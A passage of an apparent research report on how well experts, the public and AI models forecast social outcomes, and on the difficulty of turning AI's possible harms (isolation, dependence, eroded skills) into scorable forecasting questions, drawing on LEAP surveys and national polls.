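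New data also helped. Among teams that took part in both tournaments, spring forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021 had an average error of 2.54, compared with 1.99 for fall forecasts of the same months. The Forecasting Collaborative attributes the improvement to the extra information about the pandemic, which suggests that experts can learn from a shock once they have seen a few months of it.

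The objection is weaker against the comparisons with the public and the statistical methods, which had no warning of the pandemic's effects either. If expertise helps people foresee how a society will respond to isolation and fear, it should have helped in 2020. The organizers chose these statistics partly because existing theories linked them to infectious disease or social isolation. They accept that scientists might do better in normal times, but most of these statistics would then change less, and a method that predicts little change would be even harder to beat.

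If a new chatbot suddenly changed how hundreds of millions of people spend their evenings, forecasters would face the same problem as during the pandemic in 2020, when they had theories from an earlier period and no data about the new one. But they would have much more time to learn about a harm that built up over ten years. Neither tournament included forecasts more than a year ahead, so their results don't show how well anyone would forecast such a harm.

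Psychologists' predictions did not do well in a parallel study either. According to the news site PsyPost, a researcher on the project called the results of the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments "similarly disappointing". The researcher noted that people in the study still expected scientists to have a say in decisions, and argued for improving prediction methods and communicating uncertainty better.

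### Forecasting what an experiment will find

In a tournament about trends, forecasters predict what will happen, whatever the cause. Forecasts of experimental results are more relevant to assessing harm because they predict the effect of one thing on another. There is also far more evidence about the accuracy of these forecasts.

Most of the evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, the website where researchers invited forecasts about digital habits in India. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed the platform's first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts. In the 66 projects with available results, forecasters overestimated the treatments' effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect.

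Both findings can be true. Suppose forecasters predict effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 SD for three programs, and the actual effects are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Every forecast is twice the actual effect, but a government that used the forecasts to choose the best program would still choose correctly. If it also knew that forecasts are usually twice the actual effect, it could halve them and get all three right. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend a version of this, in which researchers shrink the forecasts and give more weight to forecasters with a good record.

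Academics were more accurate than other people, but experts in a study's own field were no more accurate than other academics. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so the Social Science Prediction Platform calls high confidence a warning sign in a newsletter. It adds that averaging even a few forecasts improves accuracy. Researchers have since used the platform to invite forecasts about an AI mental health app in Mexico, including how many people would use it and how it would affect them.

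Forecasters can overestimate effects so much that their forecast is worse than none. Bowen's *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reanalyzed five studies in which 640 behavioral scientists had predicted experimental results. For the three studies that tested attempts to change people's behavior, Bowen compared the scientists' predictions with a rule that always predicts no effect.

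| What the experiments tested | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 53 ways to get gym members to exercise more | 2.5 extra visits a week | About 0.17 extra visits a week |
| 22 text-message treatments about flu vaccines | 4.5 more people vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 more people |
| 126 trials of "nudges", such as reminders, by two US teams | 5.0 percentage points more people doing what the nudge encouraged | 1.6 percentage points |

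The no-effect rule was more accurate in all three comparisons, even though the treatments did work on average, because the average forecast in each study was more than double the average result. A forecast that gets the direction right but more than doubles the size of the effect has a larger error than a forecast of zero. If the true effect is 2, for example, predicting 5 gives an error of 3, while predicting zero gives an error of 2. For the same reason, someone who expected even a "small" improvement in mood from leaving Facebook would have been less accurate than someone who predicted no change.

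Experience helped a little, but scientists who had run more than five nudge trials still overestimated the effect by 2.2 percentage points when predicting these trials. Bowen tentatively suggests that people asked about a treatment focus on it and forget everything else in a person's life. Work, mood and the weather also affect whether someone goes to the gym. Forecasters asked how an AI companion affects loneliness could make the same mistake, because the question draws attention to the companion and away from the user's job, family and health.

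Scientists in the 2020 tournament tended to underestimate how much society would change, whereas the errors in experiments were overestimates. People may overestimate the effect of any single cause while underestimating how much all causes together can change a population. If so, a panel could overestimate AI's effect on loneliness and still underestimate how lonely people become.

AI systems now seem to avoid the worst of the overestimation. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans for experiments and asked them to predict the results. The models had no web access, and the results came out after each model's knowledge cutoff. Across 862 predictions from 21 papers, the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting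 the average effect in the other papers. The ranges it gave contained the result about as often as they should have, and were wider for effects that proved harder to predict.

That clearly beats the no-effect rule, which beat Bowen's scientists, although those scientists were forecasting different experiments. The typical error matters more for diffuse harms. Half of GPT-6 Astra's predictions were off by more than 0.053 SD, about as much as leaving Facebook or Instagram improved people's mood. Errors may well be smaller when the true effect is small, but if they aren't, a typical error would be large enough to make the forecast for an effect of that size either zero or double the true value.

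Vivalt also had to drop most questions before scoring them. AI systems wrote 14,103 questions from the plans for 39 studies. Most had no matching number in the finished papers, and others had results that Vivalt couldn't convert into standard deviations or that answered a slightly different question. Only 1,459, about one in ten, remained in the main analysis, even though the questions were based on detailed plans in which professional researchers had said what they would measure.

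### Why predicting no change often wins

Many measures of social life change little from one year to the next compared with the noise in the surveys that measure them, so "the same as last year" is a hard forecast to beat. Simple models also often predict politics at least as well as experts do, according to research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others that Bowen cites.

This success may mean little. For example, suppose average loneliness rises steadily by 0.05 SD over ten years, and a survey questions 1,000 randomly chosen people each year. One forecaster knows the true trend and predicts a rise of 0.005 SD after one year, while another predicts no change. With surveys of this size, sampling error typically shifts the difference between two years by about 0.045 SD, nine times the true change. The forecaster who predicts no change will therefore be closer to the survey result about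 48% of the time.

Knowledge helps more over ten years. If both forecast the whole decade, the one who predicts no change will come closer about 29% of the time. A third forecaster who correctly predicts that loneliness will rise, but expects a rise of 0.2 SD, will about 87% of the time be less accurate than the one who predicts no change.

So a forecast of no change can score well even when something changed. In a large country, even a rise of 0.05 SD can mean millions more seriously lonely people, and a health ministry that relied on the higher-scoring forecaster would have planned for none of them. It would have done better to accept the direction the third forecaster predicted but assume a smaller change.

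The prediction of no change is still a useful benchmark. Without it, nobody could tell whether an accurate panel had insight or had simply forecast a statistic that hardly moves. The same will apply to LEAP's forecasts of life satisfaction. A forecaster who beats the benchmark over many questions knows something about when and how far a measure will move.

Policymakers often care most about the chance of a sudden change, and the benchmark helps even less with that. Suppose teenage loneliness has a 3% chance each year of starting to climb steeply. A forecaster who says 0% every year will get an average Brier score of 0.0300, and one who correctly says 3% will get 0.0291. It would take a very long tournament to tell them apart. Yet the chance of at least one such climb over ten years is about 26%. A government might think that worth preparing for, but the first forecaster would have told it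 there was no risk.

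## What have forecasters been asked about AI's effects on people's lives?

LEAP is the most direct attempt so far to collect scored forecasts of how AI will enter people's lives. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the LEAP panel about once a month, mostly about technology, the economy and security. A few questions come close to covering isolation, dependence or eroded skills, but most of those concern how many people will use AI rather than how it will affect them.

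### LEAP's panel

Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who gave complete forecasts at least once in the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, five or six per survey. The organizers supply background and, where they can, a recent figure to start from. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the early surveys, about twice as long as the median expert.

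Experts earn $2,000 a year for taking part, and superforecasters earn $1,000. Both can also win prizes for accuracy, which the organizers measure with proper scoring rules. These prizes are a weak incentive for the longest forecasts, because nobody will know who was right about 2040 until 2041. Murphy and colleagues therefore also ask about nearer dates, partly to see whether people who forecast those accurately hold different views about the distant future.

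People who accept an invitation to forecast AI may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. When the organizers weighted the answers to correct for these differences, their main results barely changed.

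None of the four expert groups consists of psychologists, sociologists or doctors. This may matter less for accuracy than one would think, since specialists on the Social Science Prediction Platform predicted results in their own field no better than other academics. But specialists might still have been useful for writing the questions.

### The companionship question

In LEAP's third survey, in 2025, forecasters predicted what share of US adults will report using AI for companionship at least once a day at the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2040. As a starting point, they saw a July 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a research center, in which 6% of adults said they did this daily and 16% said they had done it at least once. Among adults under 30, 25% said they had done it at least once.

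The pollsters let people decide what companionship meant. LEAP's resolution criteria are broader and allow polls about using AI for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". A woman who asks a chatbot every night how to cope with a difficult boss might say no if asked about companionship, but yes if the question also mentions emotional support. If the poll used to resolve the question has the longer list, the share could rise well above 6% without anyone changing their habits.

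The poll must be nationally representative, come from a credible organization and date from the 12 months before the deadline. If several qualify, the institute will normally use the most recent reliable one. If none does, it will survey at least 1,000 adults itself, copying earlier polls' wording as closely as possible and asking specifically about companionship. Forecasters therefore have to predict which poll will be used as well as what people will do. The choice of poll could matter a great deal, because the 2026 polls compared in Shimabukuro (2026) put the share of Americans who use AI in roughly these ways anywhere from 4% to 27%.

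The typical expert expected daily use to reach 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040.

| End of year | Median expert forecast | Range of the middle half of experts' forecasts | Typical expert's 25th and 75th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% to 15% | 7% and 15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 10.9% to 25% | 10% and 25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16% to 40% | 15% and 45% |

The third column shows how much the experts disagreed, and the last shows how unsure each expert was. Both ranges are wide for 2040. A tenth of the experts expected more than 60% of adults to use AI for companionship daily by then. Even so, the typical expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 15%, more than double the starting figure.

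Superforecasters' predictions were similar to the experts'. The public's median for 2040 was lower, at 20%. Members of the public were also more confident, with typical 25th and 75th percentiles of 15% and 25%, a range one-third as wide as the experts'.

Murphy and colleagues describe the 15% forecast for 2030 as about 2.5 times the current level. But the forecast used the broad criteria, while the current level comes from a poll that asked only about companionship, so some of the apparent growth could be due to the difference in wording.

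Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read annual survey of the field, describes the forecast more narrowly than LEAP did. It defines AI companionship as relationships with systems designed for ongoing emotional and social support, then presents LEAP's figures as forecasts of how many adults will "use an AI companion daily". LEAP's criteria don't require a special product, so someone who confides in an ordinary chatbot can count.

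Such people are worth counting because most of the harms documented in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) involved people who turned to a chatbot for romance or mental health support, whatever the product was for. The report concludes that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots makes little sense for policy purposes.

### From use to harm

Even if every poll used the same wording, the companionship question would measure only use. If 30% of adults talked to AI every day, the question would resolve the same way whether they did so because AI comforted them on evenings they would otherwise have spent alone or because it had replaced their friends.

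Many forecasters who expected heavy use of AI companions thought Americans would become lonelier and turn to AI as a result. On that view, high use in 2040 would partly result from loneliness that had other causes. Others expected people who had never looked for AI companionship to find it in many short exchanges a day with their cars, glasses and kitchen speakers. One forecaster compared AI companions to Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021.

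Forecasters who expected less use doubted that AI could replace human contact, or thought most people would be ashamed to rely on it. Some predicted that suicides linked to AI companions would reduce trust and lead to regulation. One noted that about a quarter of US adults go to therapy and suggested that AI companionship might level off at a similar share.

Forecasting harm requires estimating the effect on each user as well as the number of users. If daily use rose from 6% to 30% of adults, and becoming a daily user made a person 0.2 SD lonelier on average, the average loneliness of all adults would rise by 0.24 × 0.2, or about 0.05 SD. If companions instead made each new user 0.2 SD less lonely, the average would fall by the same amount.

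In this example, experts' disagreement about use matters less than the missing estimate of the effect per user. With use at 16%, near the low end of their forecasts for 2040, average loneliness would rise by 0.02 SD. At 40%, it would rise by about 0.07 SD. Use within that range would change only the size of the harm, whereas a different effect per user could turn the harm into a benefit. The calculation also leaves out people who don't use AI but lose the company of friends who do.

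### Could the forecasts of use be too low?

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

In 2025, LEAP's typical expert predicted that the best AI system would score 55% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Todd reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)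 reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

The companionship forecasts could be too low for the same reason. Several forecasters who gave low estimates assumed that AI would remain a poor substitute for a person, and faster progress makes that assumption less safe. But they also expected stigma, regulation and a preference for human company to limit use, and a model's progress in mathematics doesn't necessarily weaken any of these. Todd's finding is a reason to take the higher forecasts of use more seriously, but a much weaker reason to expect more harm, because a more capable companion might be better at drawing people away from their friends or at encouraging them to call a friend.

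The first check on the forecasts will come in early 2028. If the share is far above 10%, forecasters will have underestimated how much people use AI as well as what it can do, unless the share is higher only because the poll listed more uses.

### A question about tutoring

The same survey included a question about what percentage of classroom time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools in 2027 and 2030. Murphy and colleagues left it out of their analysis because so many respondents misread it.

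No official source reported this figure, so the organizers supplied related ones. In one survey, 75% of students worldwide said they had used AI tools at some point. In another, 49% of American students said they used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least once a week. These are percentages of students, but the question concerned a percentage of hours. The organizers estimated that children spend about 28 hours a week in lessons, so an answer of 49% would mean nearly 14 hours with AI every week. A student who used ChatGPT for half an hour a week would count toward the survey's 49% but spend less than 2% of lesson time on it. Some forecasters may have confused the two measures.

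This happened on a panel of well-paid specialists who had detailed written rules. Ordinary respondents would presumably find such questions at least as confusing. A median can hide this confusion because it looks just as precise when respondents have interpreted the question differently.

Even with clearer wording, the question would not have covered how AI tutoring affects students' skills, which is what parents and teachers most want to know. Students could spend a fifth of lesson time with an AI tutor and get better at algebra, or become unable to do it without help. To get forecasts of skill loss, the organizers would have needed to ask what students can do without AI.

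### Life satisfaction in 2040

In June and July 2026, LEAP's tenth survey covered the possible benefits of AI, and one question was directly about well-being. Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the global average was 5.44 in 2025. LEAP's forecasters made conditional forecasts of this average, predicting it under different assumptions about how fast AI will progress by 2030.

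In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, most groups' medians for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6 however fast AI was assumed to progress, and none was above 6.1. But the same forecasters expected rapid progress to greatly improve health and wealth. The median expert thought US life expectancy would reach 95 years by 2100 if progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow.

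Many forecasters pointed out that the global average had barely changed in over a decade, even during the Covid pandemic and the inflation that followed. This is a sensible way to forecast a stable statistic, and it resembles predicting no change, which beats many experts. Other forecasters thought that most people wouldn't share in the wealth from AI, or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose".

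Forecasters may therefore give a flat forecast because they believe AI will hardly affect how people feel about their lives, or because they expect large effects in opposite directions, such as better health and a loss of purpose, to roughly cancel out. A government would want to respond very differently in the second case, but the medians don't show which view is more common.

A global average can also hide harm in any one country. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if their average life satisfaction fell by one point, a huge drop by the standards of well-being research, the global average would fall by only about 0.04. That is less than the rise forecasters expect by 2040, so the global average could still rise while Americans became much less satisfied with their lives.

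### Relationships, problem-solving and decisions

LEAP came closer to asking about isolation and eroded skills in its eighth survey, in April and May 2026. It asked its panel whether, over the next 20 years, AI will make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships, solving problems, making difficult decisions and thinking creatively.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public thought people would become worse at forming relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. Experts were more hopeful than the public about problem-solving and decision-making. Nearly 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. For difficult decisions, 58% of experts expected people to get better, while 37% of the public expected them to get better and 39% expected them to get worse.

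Like Pew's survey percentages, these don't show how sure anyone was, or whether the pessimists expected a slight decline or a collapse. The institute's summary doesn't mention any survey or test that could be used in 2046 to check who was right.

"Better at solving problems" could also mean better with AI's help or better alone. People will probably solve more problems with AI, just as doctors in the Danish trial found more growths with it than without it. Eroded skills, however, concern how well people solve problems alone. An expert could reasonably expect people to get better at solving problems with AI and worse at solving them alone.

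An earlier question combined all these worries with several others under the label "social-cultural anomie", one of a list of possible barriers to AI. The organizers described it as a backlash against intellectual atrophy, environmental damage and the mental health consequences of AI replacing human companionship. Forecasters predicted what share of LEAP's experts would say in 2030 that this backlash had significantly slowed AI adoption. The median expert's answer was between 20% and 25%.

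The question is about whether a backlash will slow AI down, so a low forecast doesn't mean the harms are unlikely. People may keep using a product that harms them. One forecaster remarked that television and cars had made people lazy without stopping either industry. If AI made millions of people lonelier and less capable but they used it more than ever, the correct answer would be close to zero.

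The LEAP questions that deal explicitly with harm are mostly about events and financial losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on the ninth survey, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to total $70 billion in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly and $46 billion if it progressed slowly. A slow rise in loneliness would presumably not count as an event, even if it shortened many lives, and no agency adds up its cost each year.

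### Romantic companions and heavy users

In May 2021, well before ChatGPT existed, MaxR (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters in *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI companion* how many customers the most popular such product would attract by the end of 2024. The combined median of the 83 participants was 5.84 million, with a 25% chance of fewer than 1.08 million and a 25% chance of more than 23.6 million, according to Metaculus.

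In February 2025, the question resolved as "ambiguous", so the forecasts couldn't be scored. This may be because customers are hard to count. Companies may publish registered accounts, monthly users, paying subscribers, or none of these, and an app with millions of registered accounts may have far fewer active users. Many people also use general-purpose AI products for romance. Murphy and colleagues cite a report that Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, had 20 million monthly users, but that figure doesn't show how many of them were in some kind of relationship with a character. The choice of whom to count as a customer could change the answer by more than the difference between a good forecast and a bad one.

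Metaculus has a related question about when most Americans will personally know someone who has dated an AI. One version of the community's forecast had a median of October 2032. This could happen even if only a small share of people have dated an AI. If a typical American knows 100 people well enough to hear about such a relationship, and people who date AI are spread evenly through the population, then most Americans will know one once about 0.7% of people have done it. The share would have to be much higher if people hide these relationships from their friends.

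Questions about dependence are even rarer. The closest is a play-money market, *Daily LLM assistant personal usage exceeds 2 hours for >10% of users*. It resolves as "yes" if credible public evidence shows by the end of 2026 that at least 10% of some AI assistant's daily users spend two hours or more a day on it outside work. The price implied a 52% chance, but only two people had traded.

The question defines time spent carefully but barely covers dependence. A lonely teenager who can't stop using a chatbot and a retired man happily learning Italian with one might both spend two hours a day on it. The market's resolution also depends on what companies and measurement firms choose to publish. If none of them releases a breakdown of users by time spent, the question should resolve as "no" even if a third of users are on the app all evening. A trader who knows this could bet on "no" while believing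 that heavy use is common.

### Being human in 2035

Elon University, which ran the earlier expert surveys with Pew, has continued them without scoring the answers. For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), its Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology experts how AI might change "the essence of being human" over the next decade. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 301 experts answered at least one question, and nearly 200 wrote essays.

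Of these experts, 61% expected the change to be deep and meaningful or even revolutionary. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that half expected it to be for better and for worse in fairly equal measure. That second answer would be hard to prove wrong in 2035, because nearly any technology that changes people deeply will do some good and some harm, and nobody has specified how to weigh one against the other.

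The center also asked separately about twelve human capacities. A chart in Stanford HAI's report compares the experts with 1,005 American adults who answered similar questions in July 2025. Half of the experts expected AI to do more harm than good to people's capacity and willingness to think deeply, as did 53% of the public. For decision-making and problem-solving, 30% of experts and 48% of the public expected more harm than good.

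These capacities are close to the skills that people fear losing, and the list is more complete than anything LEAP has covered. But LEAP's companionship question, despite its faults, will produce a number to check forecasts against. The Elon answers can't be checked that way, so they won't show which experts were worth listening to. The center's next canvassing, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), collected experts' warnings that AI will be much more influential within ten years, along with their calls for radical change in institutions.

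### What forecasters have not been asked

Of the three harms, isolation has received the most attention, but none of LEAP's published questions seem to be about how lonely people will be or how much time they will spend together. The private bet between Geraghty and Goldstein on how long teenagers spend with friends comes closer to measuring isolation than anything the panel has forecast. LEAP's companionship question also excludes people under 18, although the Virginia Division of Legislative Services suggests that minors may be more susceptible to emotional and relational harm. It also notes that scientific evidence about minors is limited.

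Forecasters have been asked little about dependence on AI beyond the two-person market on time spent. They don't appear to have predicted how many people will try to cut down on AI and fail, or will feel distressed when they can't use it. On mental health more broadly, the Social Science Prediction Platform's survey about an app in Mexico covered a product designed to help people, and only for the length of one experiment.

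Many people have offered opinions about AI eroding skills, but apparently no one has made a scored forecast of what people can do without AI. This is the most surprising of the three gaps, because clinics already record detection rates in colonoscopy. Tournament organizers could ask whether those rates will fall in procedures done without AI at hospitals that normally use it. To ask about loneliness or dependence, they would first have to decide what to measure.

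## Why is well-being hard to turn into a forecasting question?

Operationalization means turning a vague worry, such as isolation, into a quantity that a named source will report. National polls are the obvious source for AI companionship, but four pollsters that asked Americans about it between July 2025 and May 2026 got very different results.

### Which poll settles the question?

LEAP's starting point was a poll by AP-NORC (2025), which asked 1,437 adults how often they used AI for each of eight activities. For companionship, 75% answered "never" and 8% didn't know.

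Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults whether they ever use a chatbot, and asked only the 49% who said yes about companionship (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Of these users, 8% said they use chatbots for companionship, or 4% of all adults. On a separate question, 20% of users, or 10% of all adults, said they use chatbots for "emotional support or advice".

In a survey with the research group Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) asked only people who had used AI in the past week whether they had ever used it for "friendship or companionship". One in ten had, which is about 5% of adults. The survey left out anyone who had confided in a chatbot all last year but hadn't used AI in the past week.

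The highest figure comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The center counted anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, which included entertainment as well as companionship when lonely and romantic chat.

| Poll | Who got the question | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | All adults | Using AI for "companionship" | 16% ever, 6% daily |
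| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), February 2026 | Chatbot users | Ever using chatbots "for companionship" | 4% of adults |
| Same survey | Chatbot users | Ever using chatbots for "emotional support or advice" | 10% of adults |
| Ipsos, March 2026 | Past-week AI users | Ever using AI for "friendship or companionship" | About 5% of adults |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center (Elon), May 2026 | Adult internet users who use AI language models | Any of seven social or personal uses in six months | 27% of adult internet users |

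Two of these results seem to contradict each other. More people told AP-NORC that they use AI for companionship every day than told Pew, seven months later, that they ever do. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. AP-NORC asked about "AI", which might bring to mind a smart speaker or a character in a game, while Pew asked about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". Someone who uses a dedicated companion app might have told Pew that they don't use chatbots, in which case Pew wouldn't have asked them about companionship.

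Careless answers may also have raised AP-NORC's figure. In its poll, 2% of adults said they use AI for companionship "almost constantly", but 2% also said they use it that often for shopping. AP-NORC removed 89 interviews for poor quality, and some careless respondents probably remained. If 3% of respondents picked one of the six frequency options at random, half of them would choose a daily option, which would add about 1.5 percentage points to the measured rate of daily use for a rare behavior.

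Elon's figure is high mainly because its list of uses is so broad. Two-thirds of its "companion users" had used AI to entertain themselves. Only 20% had used it for companionship when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to what Pew and Ipsos found. But 38% of the same people, or about 10% of adult internet users, agreed that "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". The share nearly doubled within the same sample and week because people were agreeing with a statement instead of ticking an item on a list.

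Suppose a tournament had asked whether a national poll would find that at least 10% of US adults use AI for companionship, to be resolved in July 2026 from the most recent poll. That was Elon's poll, which would have resolved the question as yes. An organizer who preferred Pew's poll for its larger sample and narrower question would have resolved it as no. A forecaster who had said 90% would get a Brier score of 0.01 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, even though Americans' actual use of AI for companionship was the same in both. Pew's item on emotional support would have been even harder to resolve, because 20% of 49% is 9.8%, which Pew rounds to 10%.

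LEAP's question covers a longer list of uses and also requires daily use. Of these four pollsters, only AP-NORC asked how often people use AI specifically for companionship. Elon found that 36% of its companion users talk to chatbots daily, but that figure counts use for any purpose, including work. An organizer who overlooked this could multiply 36% by 27% and get about 10%, which happens to match the typical LEAP expert's forecast for the end of 2027.

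The best remedy is to name one pollster and copy its exact question into the resolution criteria. This removes the ambiguity, but the question still measures use rather than well-being. The pollster may also drop or reword the question, so the organizer needs a backup, such as paying for the same question on another survey.

### Loneliness, life satisfaction and dependence

Researchers mostly measure harm with questionnaires. The best-known one for loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 items. Large surveys often use a three-item version that asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each item scores 1 point for "hardly ever", 2 for "some of the time" and 3 for "often", so totals run from 3 to 9.

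AI companions could distort answers to the item about companionship. A woman who talks to a chatbot every evening and has stopped seeing her friends might truthfully answer that she hardly ever lacks companionship, so her loneliness score would improve even as she became more isolated. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, raise a related problem: someone may not feel lonely in the short term but still lose the ability to connect with other people, and self-reported loneliness would miss this. Counting hours spent with others would catch the woman's withdrawal, but it would also count people who are content alone as isolated and miss those who are miserable despite having company.

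To measure life satisfaction, LEAP's question about 2040 uses a Gallup rating that asks people to imagine a ladder running from the worst possible life for them to the best. A single number is easy to collect in many countries, but people may weigh the parts of their lives differently depending on the wording. Nilsson and colleagues found in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (2024) that the image of a ladder makes people think more about money and status than other wordings do. A loss of friendship might therefore affect people's ratings less than it affects their lives. People also adjust their expectations, so someone who has gradually got used to having few friends may give the same rating as before.

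Ruan and colleagues describe a broader approach with six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, social relationships, and financial security. If an organizer averaged the six into one index, higher incomes could cancel out worse relationships, and the index would stay flat. Ruan and colleagues propose safeguards against such trade-offs, but nobody has yet tested their framework in the field. A tournament could instead ask about each domain separately.

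Dependence is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers who study social media often adapt criteria for addiction, asking whether people think about the product constantly, need more and more of it, use it to escape bad moods, fail to cut down, feel bad without it, or neglect other things for it. These criteria can pick out people who merely like something a lot as well as people who are in trouble. Satchell and colleagues showed this in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* by rewording items from social media addiction scales to be about spending time with friends. The usual scoring methods classified 69% of their 807 participants as addicted to their friends.

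Similar caution applies to the Elon survey, in which 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" if they no longer could. Missing something doesn't necessarily mean being harmfully dependent on it, since people would also miss a good doctor. A question about dependence should probably focus on failed attempts to stop and on harm to sleep, work or relationships, although counting failed attempts would overlook dependent users who have never tried to stop.

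Pollsters can also ask people directly whether AI is harming them. Among chatbot users surveyed by Pew, 15% said chatbots hurt their relationships with other people, 13% said chatbots help, and 72% said neither. A forecasting question based on this poll would be easy to resolve, and a rise from 15% to 40% would be worth knowing about. But the poll measures what users believe about cause and effect. Someone who has drifted away from friends over several years may blame work or the friends, even if chatbots contributed.

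### Can researchers average the answers?

Even if everyone agreed on a loneliness question, an organizer who wants to compare two groups would have to turn the answers into numbers, usually by scoring "hardly ever", "sometimes" and "often" as 0, 1 and 2. This assumes that the step from "sometimes" to "often" is as large as the step from "hardly ever" to "sometimes". *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), by the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, argues against such assumptions because the answers give the order of the categories but not the distances between them, and different distances can reverse the ranking of two groups.

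Here is an invented example.

| Group | Hardly ever lonely | Sometimes | Often | Average, scored 0, 1, 2 | Average, scored 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion users | 60% | 15% | 25% | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Non-users | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Non-users are lonelier on average if the survey's answers are scored at even intervals. The ranking flips if being lonely often is more than about 2.3 times as bad as being lonely sometimes, and we can't tell from the survey whether it is.

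If users were more likely than non-users to report being lonely at least sometimes, and also more likely to report being lonely often, no change in the spacing of the three scores could reverse the ranking. But Bond and Lang point out that people who give the same answer can still differ in how lonely they are. Non-users who tick "often" might be so much lonelier than users who tick it that non-users are lonelier on average. Researchers usually handle this by assuming that the underlying feeling follows a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent findings from happiness research and concluded that none held without strong assumptions of this kind.

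Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued in reply, in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020), that many findings reverse only if people use the scale very unevenly, so that one step means many times as much as another, and that the available evidence points to fairly even use. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that people who rated their satisfaction lower were more likely to go on to leave their jobs, partners and homes, and that the relationship was close to a straight line. Such a regular pattern would be surprising if the numbers were arbitrary.

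The reply is convincing for large, consistent differences, such as the one between employed and unemployed people. It is less convincing when groups differ in opposite ways at the two ends of the scale. In the invented example, the result reverses if the second step is only a third larger than the first, which is not an extreme assumption. This matters for AI companions, which might comfort many mildly lonely people and make a few others much lonelier.

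A tournament can avoid most of the problem by asking what percentage of people will answer "often", because calculating that percentage doesn't require assuming how far apart the possible answers are. The percentage doesn't show which group is lonelier on average, but a health ministry may care more about the share of people who are often lonely.

### When people describe the same feelings differently

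Answers to the same survey question can change over time because people have started to use words differently. Education Next cites the psychologist Lucy Foulkes, who, with colleagues, has argued that the language of mental health can shape how teenagers understand their distress. In *Are mental health awareness efforts contributing to the rise in reported mental health problems?* (2023), Foulkes and Jack Andrews described two ways awareness campaigns could raise reported rates of these problems. The campaigns may help people recognize and admit to real problems they would once have hidden. They may also lead some people to interpret ordinary unhappiness as a disorder, and this interpretation can make them feel worse.

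A small change in the standard people use to answer a survey question can substantially change the result. About 40% of American high school students report persistent sadness or hopelessness. If students' distress follows a bell curve and those above a certain level answer yes, lowering that level by 0.1 standard deviations would raise the share to about 44%, even though nobody felt any different. The share would rise by the same amount if everyone became 0.1 standard deviations more distressed and kept the old standard. A forecaster who predicted 44% would get the same score in both cases.

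Chatbots might contribute to such a shift. Nearly a third of Elon's companion users had discussed their feelings with AI, and chatbots that learned to talk about emotions partly from therapy and self-help writing could teach their users clinical terms. AI could then raise reported distress without making anyone more distressed. Stigma could also distort the polls on companionship, because people who already talk to chatbots may become more willing to admit it as the practice becomes more ordinary.

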